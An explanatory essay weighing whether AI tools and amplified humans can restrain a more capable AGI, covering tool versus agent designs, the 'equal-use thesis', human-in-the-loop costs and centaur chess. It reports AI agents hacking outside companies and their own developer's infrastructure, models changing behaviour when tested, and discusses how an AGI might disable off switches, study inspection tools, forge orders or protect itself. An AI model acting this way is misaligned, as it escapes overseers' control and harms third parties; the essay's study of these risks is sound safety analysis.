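# Can AI Tools Keep a More Capable AI Safe?

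## What are a tool AI, an agent and an amplified human?

One hope for AI safety is that people with good enough tools could keep a more capable AI in check. The tools might be AI software or changes to the people themselves, such as brain implants. The idea of building machines to strengthen human thinking goes back at least to the 1950s. The idea that people will need this help to control another machine is newer.

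Suppose a team of engineers has to decide whether the design for a new AI, more capable than they are, is safe to build. They have strong AI assistants that read the code and the training plan, look for flaws, run small experiments and write up the results for the engineers to read before deciding. The engineers will almost certainly catch mistakes they would have missed alone. But if they say yes and the new system runs, it may be able to use the same assistants, or write better ones, to find holes in the engineers' checks. If the assistants help the new system at least as much as they help the engineers, they have not closed the gap between the two.

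That worry generalises to a claim we can call the equal-use thesis, that a sufficiently capable AI could use any aid available to people at least as effectively as they can. How much hope to put in tools depends on whether the thesis is true and, if it is, whether people could still stay in control.

### AGI, superintelligence and misalignment

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual tasks. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of proposals for dealing with such systems, emphasizes breadth. An AGI would perform at or above human level in a wide variety of domains, including ones new to it, whereas a chess program can beat everyone at chess but do nothing else. The survey acknowledges that a clean line between narrow and general AI is a simplification.

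Superintelligence is a stronger term than AGI, for an AI far more capable than the best humans in practically every field. Older writing tends to blur the two. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a critique of a charity that worked on AI risk, Karnofsky (2012) summarises the charity's view using "AGI" to mean a computer vastly more intelligent than humans in every relevant way, which is a superintelligence in the terms above. The difference matters for the engineers, who might cope with a system slightly more capable than they are but have no chance against one that is far more capable.

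A misaligned AI pursues goals that conflict with what its developers or users intend. Indifference would be enough to cause this conflict, even without hostility. Sotala and Yampolskiy explain that extra resources and continued existence help with almost any goal, so a competent system with an odd goal would tend to acquire resources and protect itself. Misuse is a separate problem, in which the AI does what its owner wants but the owner wants something terrible.

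### Tools, agents and oracles

Karnofsky's example of a tool is Google Maps. The software scores several possible routes based on things like distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. The driver then decides whether to follow that route, change a setting to get another, or ignore the directions.

A tool AI is an AI that gives answers, analyses or plans and leaves every decision and action to a person. The operator is the person or group that uses it and decides what to do with its output. An operator could be a driver, a company's safety team or a government. An agent is an AI that chooses and carries out actions to pursue a goal, with little or no human approval of each step.

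Karnofsky describes a tool and an agent as two short programs that share a first step. Given a data set D, each calculates which action A would maximise some quantity P. The tool then summarises that calculation for the user, including what A is, what it would probably lead to, and which other actions score well, while the agent executes A. In this account, a programmer can turn one into the other by replacing a single instruction, as long as the calculating and the executing are separate in the code. He gives the example of Watson, the IBM system that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. It ran as an agent on the show, but it could just as easily have displayed its top candidate answers with a score beside each.

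The same goes for a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. One program might show the model's text to an engineer. Another might run the text as a command on a computer, feed the result back to the model, and repeat until the model reports that the job is finished. The model is identical in both cases. If the engineers ask about a suspicious piece of code and the model writes a fix, the first program leaves a person to read the fix and decide whether to use it. The second program applies the fix, runs the tests, and starts the model on the next problem. "Tool" and "agent" therefore describe the whole arrangement of model, software and people more than the model itself.

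An agent can also turn itself into a tool by taking no action except communicating, as *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* points out. The essay argues that agents can therefore match tools where acting doesn't help and outperform them where it does, at least if they learn when not to act.

A system can fall between a tool and an agent. Karnofsky would let a tool collect extra data through a small set of pre-approved actions, and would let its operators skip particular reviews once experience had shown that those steps work as intended. Each skipped review makes the system slightly more like an agent. The same shift can happen without any change to the software, because users who rely on a tool check less of its output before acting on it. If an engineer approves two hundred of an assistant's suggestions an hour, the assistant is making most of the decisions, even though it is still formally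 a tool AI.

In late 2026 the leading models are used as both tools and agents. AI companies offer them as chat assistants and also as agents that write and run code, operate websites and other software, and go through many steps before a person looks at the result. Some actions still need human approval, and how many depends on the product and the customer's settings. People still dispute whether any of these systems counts as an AGI, but a model does not have to be one to work as an agent.

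An oracle is an AI that can only answer questions. Karnofsky argues that it works differently inside from a tool, though many writers treat the two as closely related and they can look the same from the outside. The oracles he had read about came with a utility function, a numerical score for outcomes that the AI works to maximise. In one version, the oracle is an agent in a box, which people hope to control by force. In another, its designers have written the utility function carefully enough to motivate it to answer helpfully. A tool in his sense has no such overall score to raise, so he sees no reason to expect it to trick anyone. It is much harder to tell whether a very capable system could work this way than whether Google Maps does.

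### Three kinds of amplification

Amplification is anything that increases what a person can do. It takes very different forms, and the equal-use thesis does not apply to all of them in the same way.

External tools are the most familiar kind. IEEE's *Intelligence Amplification*, a reference page from the engineers' professional association, describes a set-up in which the human still does the thinking and the machine extends what the human can perceive, reason about and act upon. Search engines, simulators and the engineers' assistants are all external tools. They leave the person unchanged, and anyone else with access can use them, including an AGI, which is why the thesis looks most natural for tools like these.

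Changes to the human body or brain work differently. These are usually implants, but drugs and genetic changes also count. Sotala and Yampolskiy list merging with machines among the more promising medium-term responses to AGI, separately from confining an AGI and from building an oracle. An AGI has no brain, so it cannot use a brain implant, and the thesis holds here only if the AGI can make an equivalent gain some other way. Faster hardware and changes to its own software are the obvious candidates, and their survey lists both as ways that AGIs might quickly become much more intelligent.

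The remaining kind of tool acts on the AI itself. Inspection means looking inside a system to work out what it is computing, monitoring means watching what it does while it runs, and shutdown means being able to stop it. Inspection is difficult because a modern AI consists mostly of an enormous set of numbers that nobody can read directly. These tools strengthen the operators by exposing or limiting the AI, so it is not clear what it would mean for an AGI to use them "at least as effectively". An off switch, for example, is of little use to the AI it turns off. But a misaligned AGI would have a reason to disable the switch, and it could study an inspection tool to learn what the inspectors look for. The thesis therefore needs an extra argument about evasion and sabotage for these tools.

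One product can belong to more than one kind. The engineers' assistants are external tools when they draft a report and inspection tools when the engineers use them to examine the internals of the new system.

### The older idea of amplifying people

The phrase "amplifying intelligence" comes from the British cybernetician W. Ross Ashby. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), he argued that solving a problem is largely, perhaps entirely, a matter of selecting the right item from a set of possibilities, and that selection can be amplified much as physical power can. A stoker who shovels coal into a furnace keeps a whole factory running because his small effort releases far more energy. Ashby's *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (1956) gives an example of amplified selection. A man who needs a plumber picks one of the two he knows, which is a selection of one bit. His secretary then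 finds that plumber's number among 50,000 in the directory, a selection of 15.6 bits. A workman whose muscles supply about a tenth of a horsepower may have a thousand horsepower at his disposal, ten thousand times as much. Ashby applied the same ratio to an ordinary IQ of 100 and got an IQ of a million.

By the definitions above, though, Ashby's amplifier is an agent. His main example is a machine connected to the real economy and built to settle only when certain conditions hold, such as fewer than 100,000 people unemployed and fewer than ten violent crimes a week. Until then, the machine keeps disturbing the economy and rejecting each state that results "without further reference to the designer". No person approves the changes, and the machine could settle on any arrangement that met the conditions, including ones its designer would hate. Someone who asks for an intelligence amplifier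 may therefore get an agent, which could be misaligned.

The psychologist and computing pioneer J. C. R. Licklider kept people more firmly in charge. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) proposed a partnership in which people set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results while computers do the routine work. Licklider had tracked his own working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, by finding information, calculating and plotting graphs. He was his only subject, and said that the sample was inadequate. He thought machines alone would probably dominate thinking in the distant future, after a "fairly long interim" of partnership that he guessed might last 10 years or 500.

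Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, argued in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962) that people extend their abilities through artifacts, language, methodology and training. He wanted to improve the whole system of a trained person with their equipment and methods. He imagined an architect with a computer "clerk" that redraws the building as he works and calculates that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. The architect then decides what to do about the window. If Engelbart was right, giving the engineers an assistant is only part of amplifying them, because they also have to learn how to work with it and when to doubt it.

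In all of these schemes, the machine helps the human, and the difficulty comes from the problem, whether that is an economy, a scientific question or a hillside. The worry about what a second, more capable machine might do with the same equipment came later.

### Safe tools, substitutes and restraints

Arguments about tool AI often run together three questions, and a good answer to one can pass for an answer to another.

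To judge whether the tool itself is safe to use, the engineers have to ask whether an assistant's report could mislead them, by accident or otherwise, and whether they would notice.

The company would have less reason to build an AGI if its existing assistants could replace it by providing the cures, designs and profits that the company wants. Karnofsky claims that an AGI that runs only as a tool would be far safer than an agent and still extraordinarily useful, so his case covers both safety and replacement. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) instead proposes replacing one general agent with a wide range of AI services. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues against replacement mainly on grounds of competition, because users will prefer agents that get more done. Even if that argument is entirely correct, it doesn't show that any particular tool is dangerous.

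A safe tool may still be unable to restrain an AGI that already exists. Nobody expects Google Maps, for example, to stop a misaligned AGI. Even if tools are a good substitute for agents, restraint may still be needed, because one company's decision to stay with tools does not bind its rivals. Karnofsky considered the possibility that somebody would launch an agent anyway to win a race for power, and he proposed security measures to prevent this. The question of restraint arises if those measures fail, or if the engineers read the reports and wrongly approve the launch. The equal-use thesis also applies most strongly in these cases, because only then is there an AGI to use the tools.

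## Why would an AGI gain at least as much from a tool as its human operator?

The equal-use thesis is that for every tool people have, an AGI with that tool is at least as capable as a person with it. There seems to be no canonical statement of the thesis, but several writers have come close to stating it, usually in a line or two while arguing for something else.

The thesis compares how capable the AGI and the person are once both have the tool, not how much each improves. A pocket calculator helps a person a lot but does nothing for an AGI that can already multiply. So an AGI doesn't always gain as much from a tool as a person does, but the thesis still holds because the AGI with the calculator multiplies at least as well as the person with one. A tool can therefore narrow the gap without contradicting the thesis, and can even close it, since "at least as capable" allows a tie.

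### Where the thesis comes from

Kokotajlo (2022) gives the closest short version of this argument in *Why agents are powerful*. He considers the hope that people with AI tools will always stay ahead of AI agents, and replies that "AGI agents can use the AI tools too." He compares the human operator to a passenger. A dirt bike makes some use of its rider's strength and balance, but in a more powerful vehicle the passenger's muscles are dead weight. He thinks a sufficiently powerful system would likewise do best if the human stayed out of the way. He calls his theory a beta version and says he has nothing like a proof.

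*Human ≠ AGI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) defines an agent as general if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn, and argues that people fail this test. In one example, from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, someone cuts a baby's optic nerve and reconnects its million fibres in a random order. The same information would reach the brain, but the child would never learn to see as well as it otherwise would have. Computers have no such fixed wiring, and Yampolskiy writes that they can run any algorithm a person uses, as well as some that people cannot run. If using a tool well means following some procedure, a computer could follow it too.

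I don't think that gets all the way to the thesis.

The AGI would still have to find the procedure and run it without using too many resources. Yampolskiy also says that his definition makes AGI the same thing as superintelligence, so for his AGI the thesis is close to true by definition. An AGI in the weaker sense only has to match people at nearly all intellectual tasks, and using a particular tool could be one of the exceptions. Kokotajlo imagines a first "mildly superhuman" AGI that cannot process images or control a body. Such a system would be hopeless with a microscope, so for it the thesis probably holds for most software, but not for every tool.

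In their survey, Sotala and Yampolskiy make a related claim about proposals to absorb AGIs into society under laws that bind them much as they bind people. They argue that enforcing these laws against AGIs "could not be left to just humans or narrow AIs", because even a gradual rise would eventually give AGIs great power. The enforcers would have to include AGIs with acceptable values. Sotala and Yampolskiy separately discuss the idea that people might use technology to keep up, which they describe as an attempt to give both sides a level playing field. If the equal-use thesis is true, technology alone won't achieve this.

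The fullest argument is in a footnote to the essay *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*. It is a response to Nick Szabo, a computer scientist who expected specialised machines to beat any general intelligence in the marketplace. According to the footnote, buyers will be choosing between a person using the specialised machine and an AGI using it. The AGI can be worse than the machine at the machine's own job and still win, as long as it is slightly better than a person at using the machine.

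Szabo's side could answer that the tools might not need anyone to use them. The essay's reply is that if the tools cover every human skill, including choosing which tool to use, then together they amount to an AGI. If they don't, an AGI that has the missing skill could gain an advantage. This reply is a little hasty, because a collection of tools could cover every skill without pursuing any goal of its own.

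### Speed, copies and direct access

The simplest reason to believe the thesis is speed. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that if an AGI thought just twice as fast as a person and all else were equal, it would beat that person at any intellectual task with a time limit.

People are slow in a way that tools don't fix. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds* (2026) describes a survey by Zheng and Meister, who estimated that people turn choices into results at around 10 bits per second in typing, movement, perception and memory. In typing, the choice of key counts towards that figure, but how hard it is pressed does not, because that doesn't change the text. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (2026) gives about 39 bits per second for speech, across 17 languages, and notes that the 10-bit figure is disputed. Sauerbrei and Pruszynski object that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought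 but not for the unconscious control of movement. But the engineers who have to decide whether a new AI is safe to build work by deliberate thought, so the limit would still apply to them. Their final yes or no is only one bit, but reading enough to get it right is slow.

An AGI can also be copied. Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* lists copyability, better communication and the transfer of skills among the things that could put a digital mind ahead of a human one. Kokotajlo gives an example of how these advantages might make up for an AGI's inefficiency. His first AGI needs 100 times as much computing power as a human brain and 100 times as much experience to learn anything, but the company that built it can run 100,000 copies that share what they learn. If one copy discovers how to get the most out of a code-reading assistant, the rest know it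 too, whereas the engineers would have to train each other. Running many copies at once is already normal. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure from the AI company Anthropic of about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering there at any one time in August 2026.

An AI can also operate software directly. *Nervous About ChatGPT?* (2023) predicted that a language model could use a keyboard and cursor as a person would, and so run any program its user can. Agents now do this routinely. They can often skip the screen by sending commands straight to the program and reading the results as data.

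An AGI should therefore lose less of a tool's benefit than its human operator does. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, accepts that an ability inside one's own mind is smoother to use than an external tool, but doubts that this matters much for big decisions. Someone who multiplies quickly in their head may buy cheaper groceries, but they probably won't make better large financial choices, because anyone will find a calculator for those. By this reasoning, engineers using an external tool lose little when they have a month to decide whether to approve a design, but a lot when they have to stop an attack already under way.

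There are losses on the AGI's side too. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) points out that AI agents coordinate in ordinary language, which is vaguer than the protocols conventional programs use. This is one reason adding more agents often helps less than people expect.

### What it costs to keep a person in the process

Amdahl's law, a formula from parallel computing, shows how the human share of a job limits the benefit of a faster tool:

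speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/a)

Here h is the share of the original work left to the human, and a is how many times faster the tool does the rest. Suppose a safety review used to take 100 hours, and the engineers keep 5 hours of judgement for themselves, so h = 0.05. A tool that works 100 times faster (a = 100) cuts the other 95 hours to 57 minutes. The whole review then takes just under 6 hours, a speed-up of about 17 times. If the tool becomes ten times faster again, the review still takes a little over 5 hours. The speed-up rises to just under 20 and can never pass 20, because the engineers' 5 hours remain.

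Now suppose an AGI does the whole review, including the judgement, at the tool's speed. It finishes in one hour with the slower tool and in six minutes with the faster one.

| Speed of the tool | Speed-up if a person keeps 5% | Speed-up if a person keeps 1% | Speed-up with no person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| 100 times | 17 | 50 | 100 |
| 1,000 times | 20 | 91 | 1,000 |

Relying on a human operator slows the work only a little when the tool is modest. This slowdown grows as the tool improves, so building a better assistant may widen the difference in speed between human operators and an AGI with the same assistant.

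The table also shows why companies want to shrink the human share. Sotala and Yampolskiy make the same point about AI development, but they overstate the speedup. They write that cutting human insight from 50% to 1% could make development ninety-nine times faster, when the formula gives at most fifty. Pistillo and colleagues find this pressure inside AI companies today. They cite Anthropic's report that about 80% of the time in sessions with Claude, its AI model, goes to waiting for human input. Removing that waiting would make a session up to five times faster. People have already given up most of the reviewing. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of them.

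Better tools alone may not remove the human share of the work. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) models a job as a series of decisions, some of which are new to the AI, so a person has to say what they want. In one set of simulations where 30% of the decisions were new, a much more capable AI cut human effort from about 0.84 units per decision to 0.36, but a job twice as long still took twice the human effort. Liang acknowledges that this result largely follows from the assumptions. The model also leaves out an AI with goals of its own. A misaligned AGI wouldn't need a person to specify anything, so the goals that make it dangerous would also save it that time.

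The formula measures only speed, not whether the answer is right, and the 5 hours of human judgement might catch a fatal mistake. We need experiments on human-AI teams to measure how much human operators help or hinder.

The fully automated figures are also too high. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* adds a term for the effort lost in coordination. If 100 agents work at 80% efficiency, the automated gain falls from 100 to 80, which is still about five times the gain with a person in the process. Delays in the outside world reduce the gain more, because a laboratory test or a regulator's approval takes as long for an AGI as for anyone else. If the 100-hour review included 5 hours of waiting for a physical test, an AGI with the fastest tool would finish about twice as fast as the engineers, rather than fifty times as fast. *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* finds few good uses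 for its magic room for much the same reason. Programmers could do a year's work there in a day, but somebody would still have to test it outside.

People can also use a fast tool to do more in the same time, rather than to finish a fixed job sooner. Liang takes this idea from a rival formula called Gustafson's law. The engineers could still take their 5 hours and have the assistant run a thousand times as many tests. That wouldn't help in a race, but it could make the review much better.

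### From the thesis to "tools cannot keep us safe"

The thesis says nothing about safety. To conclude that tools cannot keep people safe from an AGI, someone would need all of these premises:

1. **Access:** the AGI has the tool, or something equivalent.
2. **Skill:** it uses the tool at least as well as people do.
3. **Parity:** people are safe only if they match the AGI in general capability.
4. **No lasting lead:** people don't have enough extra time or resources to make up the difference.

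Even with these, people could match the AGI and so meet the parity condition. The argument also has to assume that the AGI starts ahead and that the tool doesn't close the gap.

The equal-use thesis supplies only the skill premise. It is about an AGI that has the tool, so it doesn't establish whether the AGI will get it, though by default it probably will. *llms as a planning overhang*, a forum post about language models, argues that forecasting and planning tools built before agents arrive would be ready for those agents to consult. An agent with little talent for planning could then act on very good plans. According to Pistillo and colleagues, AI companies are also giving their agents much of the access an employee would have.

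A government or company could restrict some tools to people, but the restriction would have to withstand attempts to get around it. Pistillo and colleagues report that misaligned agents have already tried to hack government websites and outside companies. An AGI that couldn't steal a tool might still be able to write its own version.

The parity premise has the least support. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, quotes three conditions from the economist Joshua Gans under which people face a control problem: the AI's interests differ from theirs, it does best with more resources than they and anyone no stronger than them have, and it is more powerful than they are. The third condition concerns power, and intelligence is only one source of it. Grace lists money, social standing, allies and evident trustworthiness as others. She points out that elephants don't rule gnats, and knows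 of no reason to think that a difference in intelligence must eventually outweigh these other sources.

The premise of a lasting lead depends on who builds the AGI and how long everyone else has to prepare. A head start or a much larger supply of computing power could matter even if the AGI makes better use of every tool.

### Tools that wouldn't work for an AGI

Some tools do nothing unless the right person uses them. A judge's signed order can close a data centre because police officers and technicians accept the judge's authority. An AGI could write a better order, but nobody would have to obey it. Grace argues that what people can do depends heavily on whether they are employed, listened to, paid or even president, and that society may choose not to give AI systems the same standing. Pistillo and colleagues make a similar distinction within AI companies between being able to make a decision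 and having the authority to make it. AI agents write most of the code at Anthropic, but senior people at the leading companies still make the major decisions about whether to go ahead with training or release.

These are real exceptions to the thesis, but people can give up the authority they depend on. Pistillo and colleagues write that the companies themselves expect AI agents to develop their successors without human involvement by 2027 or 2028. For that to happen, authority would have to pass to the agents. People can also keep formal authority but approve whatever the AI recommends. An AGI that cannot sign an order might forge one, or persuade the judge to sign.

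Physical custody is a slightly different case. If engineers keep the only key to a room with a circuit breaker, an AGI without a body can't turn the key. By contrast, the AGI could use a password kept in a safe if it had it, so the safe only blocks access. Both arrangements can fail because people can act for an AI. *Nervous About ChatGPT?* noted in 2023 that a language model could hand a task to a person through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay.

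Tools that act on the AGI itself are the other exception. Yampolskiy's examples include an off switch, a tripwire, and an environment that limits what the AGI can reach. A more capable AGI ought to be better at evading or disabling them.

*On Controllability of AI* reports general agreement that such methods are temporary at best. There is already some evidence of problems with the tests developers use to detect misalignment, which are similar to tripwires. According to Pistillo and colleagues, models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them and change their behaviour. Standard tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary commercial models from ones that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. This is a serious problem if the engineers rely on those tests before approving a launch. It doesn't show that every restraint fails, and a temporary one could still be very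 useful if it held for the months they spent deciding.

### How the thesis can be true and the conclusion false

Even if an AGI uses every ordinary tool better than people do, people might still be safe because they don't have to beat it at everything. The engineers only need to notice a dangerous design and refuse to run it, and checking a design may be easier than producing one.

The gap might also be small. Grace argues that the fair comparison is between an AI agent and people with the best tools of the day. An AI agent that made art would have been far faster than a human artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than one in late 2022 with an image generator. Some tasks also leave little room to improve on people. At noughts and crosses, for example, no amount of intelligence can beat someone who plays perfectly. Grace thinks that where the gap is small, AI systems would gain power more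 slowly, and people could respond with ordinary measures such as subsidies for human involvement. Employers would also have a reason to prefer people with tools, because they can't verify an AI system's goals.

The thesis also compares one AGI with one person, and an AGI somewhat more capable than any individual would still be far less capable than a large society. Grace points out that the Manhattan Project took around a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it. Kokotajlo's 100,000 copies answer this only if the AGI can get the computers to run them on.

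The two writers disagree most about whether a small advantage grows. Kokotajlo compares a slightly more capable agent to a slightly hotter fire that starts in the corner of a burning city, spreads a bit faster and usually ends up burning most of what is left. In his view, agents use knowledge, money and power to get more of the same, so the agent that does this best will soon win. Grace replies that most people get their power by buying a share of what society produces, and that an AI system would probably have no wages to spend because its owners would keep the money. An AGI's advantage would grow only if it could keep what it gains, whether through pay, theft or influence, and its skill with the engineers' tools doesn't determine whether it can.

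## What does keeping a human operator cost or add?

Waiting for a human operator slows an AI down, but the delay might be worthwhile if the operator makes the work better or safer. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* predicts that people will mostly stop using human operators anyway, because an AI that acts for itself will be more profitable than a tool and eventually more intelligent. Drexler thinks people can stay in charge without losing much speed. There is a fair amount of evidence from chess, laboratory experiments and software companies, but almost all of it is about how much work gets done and how well, and very little is about safety.

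### Why buyers would choose agents

The essay's economic argument starts from the premise that people pay for results. A driver wants to arrive, and directions are only a means to that. A trader wants a profit, and advice on which share to hold for the next few microseconds is useless because it expires before a person can read it.

Human delay is especially costly in high-frequency trading, where a rival with no people in the process will trade first. In 2012, faulty software lost Knight Capital, an American trading firm, hundreds of millions of dollars in under an hour. According to the essay, this was unsurprising because such a firm could not keep many people in the process and stay profitable, which made it hard for anyone to find the fault before the losses mounted. A firm may also choose an agent with somewhat worse judgement than a person if the agent is much cheaper or faster.

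Another of the essay's examples, YouTube's change of recommendation system, is weak evidence of what is lost by keeping a human operator. YouTube replaced a system that predicted the next video a viewer would watch with one trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and learns from a reward. The new system took account of how each recommendation would affect what people watched later, and its lead developer called it YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years. But nobody had been approving the old system's recommendations one by one, so the gain came from pursuing a longer-term goal rather than from removing human approval.

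The essay also argues that operators get worse at their job as the tool improves. Drivers who always follow GPS directions stop learning the roads and eventually make more mistakes than they correct. It adds that human error now causes the vast majority of airline accidents, so it is unclear whether pilots still make flying safer. But accident statistics include the crashes that pilots cause and leave out the ones they prevent, so they can't show whether pilots reduce crashes overall.

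According to the essay, laws, unusual situations and the fear of a rare disaster could all slow the move to agents, but the pressure to make that move is likely to continue. The Pentagon long insisted that a person would always make the decision to fire, but by 2019 it had begun writing about autonomous weapons that people would audit only afterwards.

### Does acting make an AI more intelligent?

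The essay also claims that agents will be better than tools at answering questions, because agents can choose what to learn from. Without this claim, a tool could still be as clever as an agent and only less convenient.

Suppose an AI has to find the temperature at which a chemical breaks down, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees. If it is given results from random temperatures, it needs roughly a thousand of them to get within about a degree. If it picks each test itself, it can try 500 degrees first, then 250 or 750 depending on the result, and keep halving the range. Ten tests are enough, because ten halvings shrink the range to just under one degree. On simple problems like this one, choosing the tests reduces the number of results needed for an error of ε from around 1/ε to around log(1/ε).

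The essay finds the same advantage at every level of an AI's construction. A system can choose which parts of an input to concentrate on, how long to keep computing, which examples to train on and even how to design its successor. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, first reached professional level by learning to predict the moves in records of human games. It then became better than any human by playing against itself, which let it explore positions that never appeared in those records. Some skills would be almost impossible to learn passively. A collection of random robot-arm movements would probably contain no successful grips to imitate.

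Passive learning can itself be dangerous. Go programs that learn only from human games can respond badly to certain long forcing sequences, because people know not to play them and so they rarely appear in the records. A tool that has seen only what competent people do may handle anything else very badly.

All this takes more computing power and is harder to build, but I think the larger problem with the argument is that most of these actions are harmless. AlphaGo can play itself all night and then show a person the move it rates highest, so it acts as an agent while training but is used as a tool. Nobody needs to approve how long a program spends on a problem. The argument matters for safety where the useful experiments happen in the outside world, or on computers connected to it, and each one needs permission. Even there, choosing experiments well partly helps the operator, since ten well-chosen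 chemical tests are much easier to approve than a thousand random ones.

### Where Drexler would put the people

Drexler answers the worry about speed by distinguishing three roles people can play in AI research. They participate when they carry out a step themselves, so the work has to wait for them. They guide it when they set its objectives and assess the results. They monitor it when they watch things like information flows, computing use and the abilities of finished components, and step in if something looks dangerous. Only participation has to slow the research down. An automated system could try a thousand training methods overnight, and the engineers could decide in the morning which results to pursue.

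Drexler distinguishes basic research from its applications. A better training method doesn't affect the world until someone builds a product with it, so he thinks the fast part of research can run almost unattended while people concentrate on what comes out. He doesn't specify what they would have to look for.

The boundary has already failed at least once. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company also discovered that agents had compromised its own research infrastructure. It shut down a service it used for training, restored it with much tighter restrictions, and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. These systems had affected the outside world before they became a product. Monitoring "need not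 impose delays", but in this case its findings led to a long one.

On 7 August, OpenAI found early signs that its new model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities, and it restricted Astra to more secure research environments. Over the following week, computing power for Astra-class experiments fell by a further 59%. Computing power for other models rose by 17%, which made up for about 85% of the fall, so the total barely changed. This supports Drexler's view that control doesn't have to slow research much overall, though it also means that the restriction mostly moved research to other models. Computing power is only a crude measure of progress.

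Drexler's other reply is that people can still make strategic decisions. He concedes that AI will take over "tactical" choices such as steering missiles and trading shares, where a slow decision loses. Strategic choices have higher stakes and allow more time, and people often disagree about what would count as success. He argues that an AI that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options for a person to choose from. Even a long-term strategy can include fast responses. For example, American planners have revised their nuclear strategy over decades, and it still allows for an immediate counterstrike. In an emergency, a leader could scan a list of good options and choose by instinct.

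He also rejects the assumption that a human operator is purely a disadvantage. Finding out what people want is part of designing something for them, so skipping that step doesn't save any useful time. I find this convincing for a house or a hospital, but less so when the only human control left is a gut choice from a menu, because whoever wrote the menu has then made most of the decision.

### What happened to human-computer chess teams

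Chess is the clearest test of a human operator's value, because people have played it with computers for decades and the results are public. In 1998, a year after losing a match to IBM's Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, with each player using a chess program. They drew 3–3. Kasparov hoped that combining human strategy with computer calculation would produce better chess than either alone, and for some years these teams, which people called centaurs, did play better.

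Starting in 2005, a series of online "freestyle" chess tournaments allowed any combination of people and machines. Two amateurs, Steven Cramton and Stephen Zackery, won the first one against a field that included grandmasters with their own computers. They weren't the best chess players there, but they were very good at using chess programs. Their win supports the idea that skill with a tool can matter more than skill at the underlying job, which the equal-use thesis also depends on.

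*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* describes how people then contributed less. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later, players let the programs do most of the playing and added strength by choosing among the moves that several programs suggested. By around 2007, according to the essay, wins increasingly came from human mistakes that the opposing program could exploit, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People still helped by preparing openings. The 2007 date is debatable, since Kasparov said in 2017 that a centaur with the right operator could outperform the best machine. In a freestyle tournament that year, though, a program playing alone came first and the best centaur came third.

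People no longer even choose between chess programs. *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, explains that the programs became so strong that there was no longer any point in a person choosing. Different programs now work on quite different principles, so picking the right one for a position has become useful again, but another program does the picking. That job is uncomfortably close to the role Drexler gives to people. However, everyone agrees on what it means to win at chess, so a program that chooses between moves can learn from who won. There is no such record for choosing between, say, faster economic growth and a safer AI industry.

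People remained useful for longer in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use any program. Edwards (2023), who had just won the 32nd world championship, describes how that changed in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*. In 2017 he beat the reigning Russian correspondence champion with a twelfth move that he thought of himself and confirmed by computer. The programs had missed the move because it seems to lose a piece on a quick search. Then much stronger programs based on neural networks arrived.

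In the world final, Edwards spent 37 moves manoeuvring to force one of his opponent's pawns forward. He thought he could force it one square further, but that would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which the rules make a draw. He tried another plan and still drew. He won the title with two more wins than losses, and one of the wins came from a clerical error. An earlier champion, Hans Berliner, had twelve more wins than losses. Strong correspondence events now regularly end without a single win.

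The comparison between fast and slow chess helps Drexler somewhat. With days to think, a person was still finding moves that the machines missed about ten years after the date the essay gives for fast games, but the extra time only postponed the change. The draws are harder to interpret. They could mean that people have nothing left to add, or that the players' programs are now so close to perfect that nobody could. For the engineers judging a new AI, a draw might be good enough, because a defender only needs to avoid losing. But few things outside chess are as well balanced as its starting position.

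### Experiments on people and AI together

Most work is less structured than chess. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) collected 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured how well people and an AI did alone and together. The paper put the 370 comparisons from these experiments on one scale using Hedges' g, the gap between two averages measured in standard deviations. By convention, about 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

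| What the team is compared with | Average effect (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Whichever was better alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The person, where the person was better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The AI, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

AI helped people a lot, but on average the stronger partner would have done better alone. Working together improved the result when the person was the stronger partner and made it worse when the AI was.

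One set of experiments in the collection illustrates this by using the same design for different tasks. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people who saw the AI's answer 69%. When the task was to identify birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average, which weakens the case that a tool will be safe because it explains its answers.

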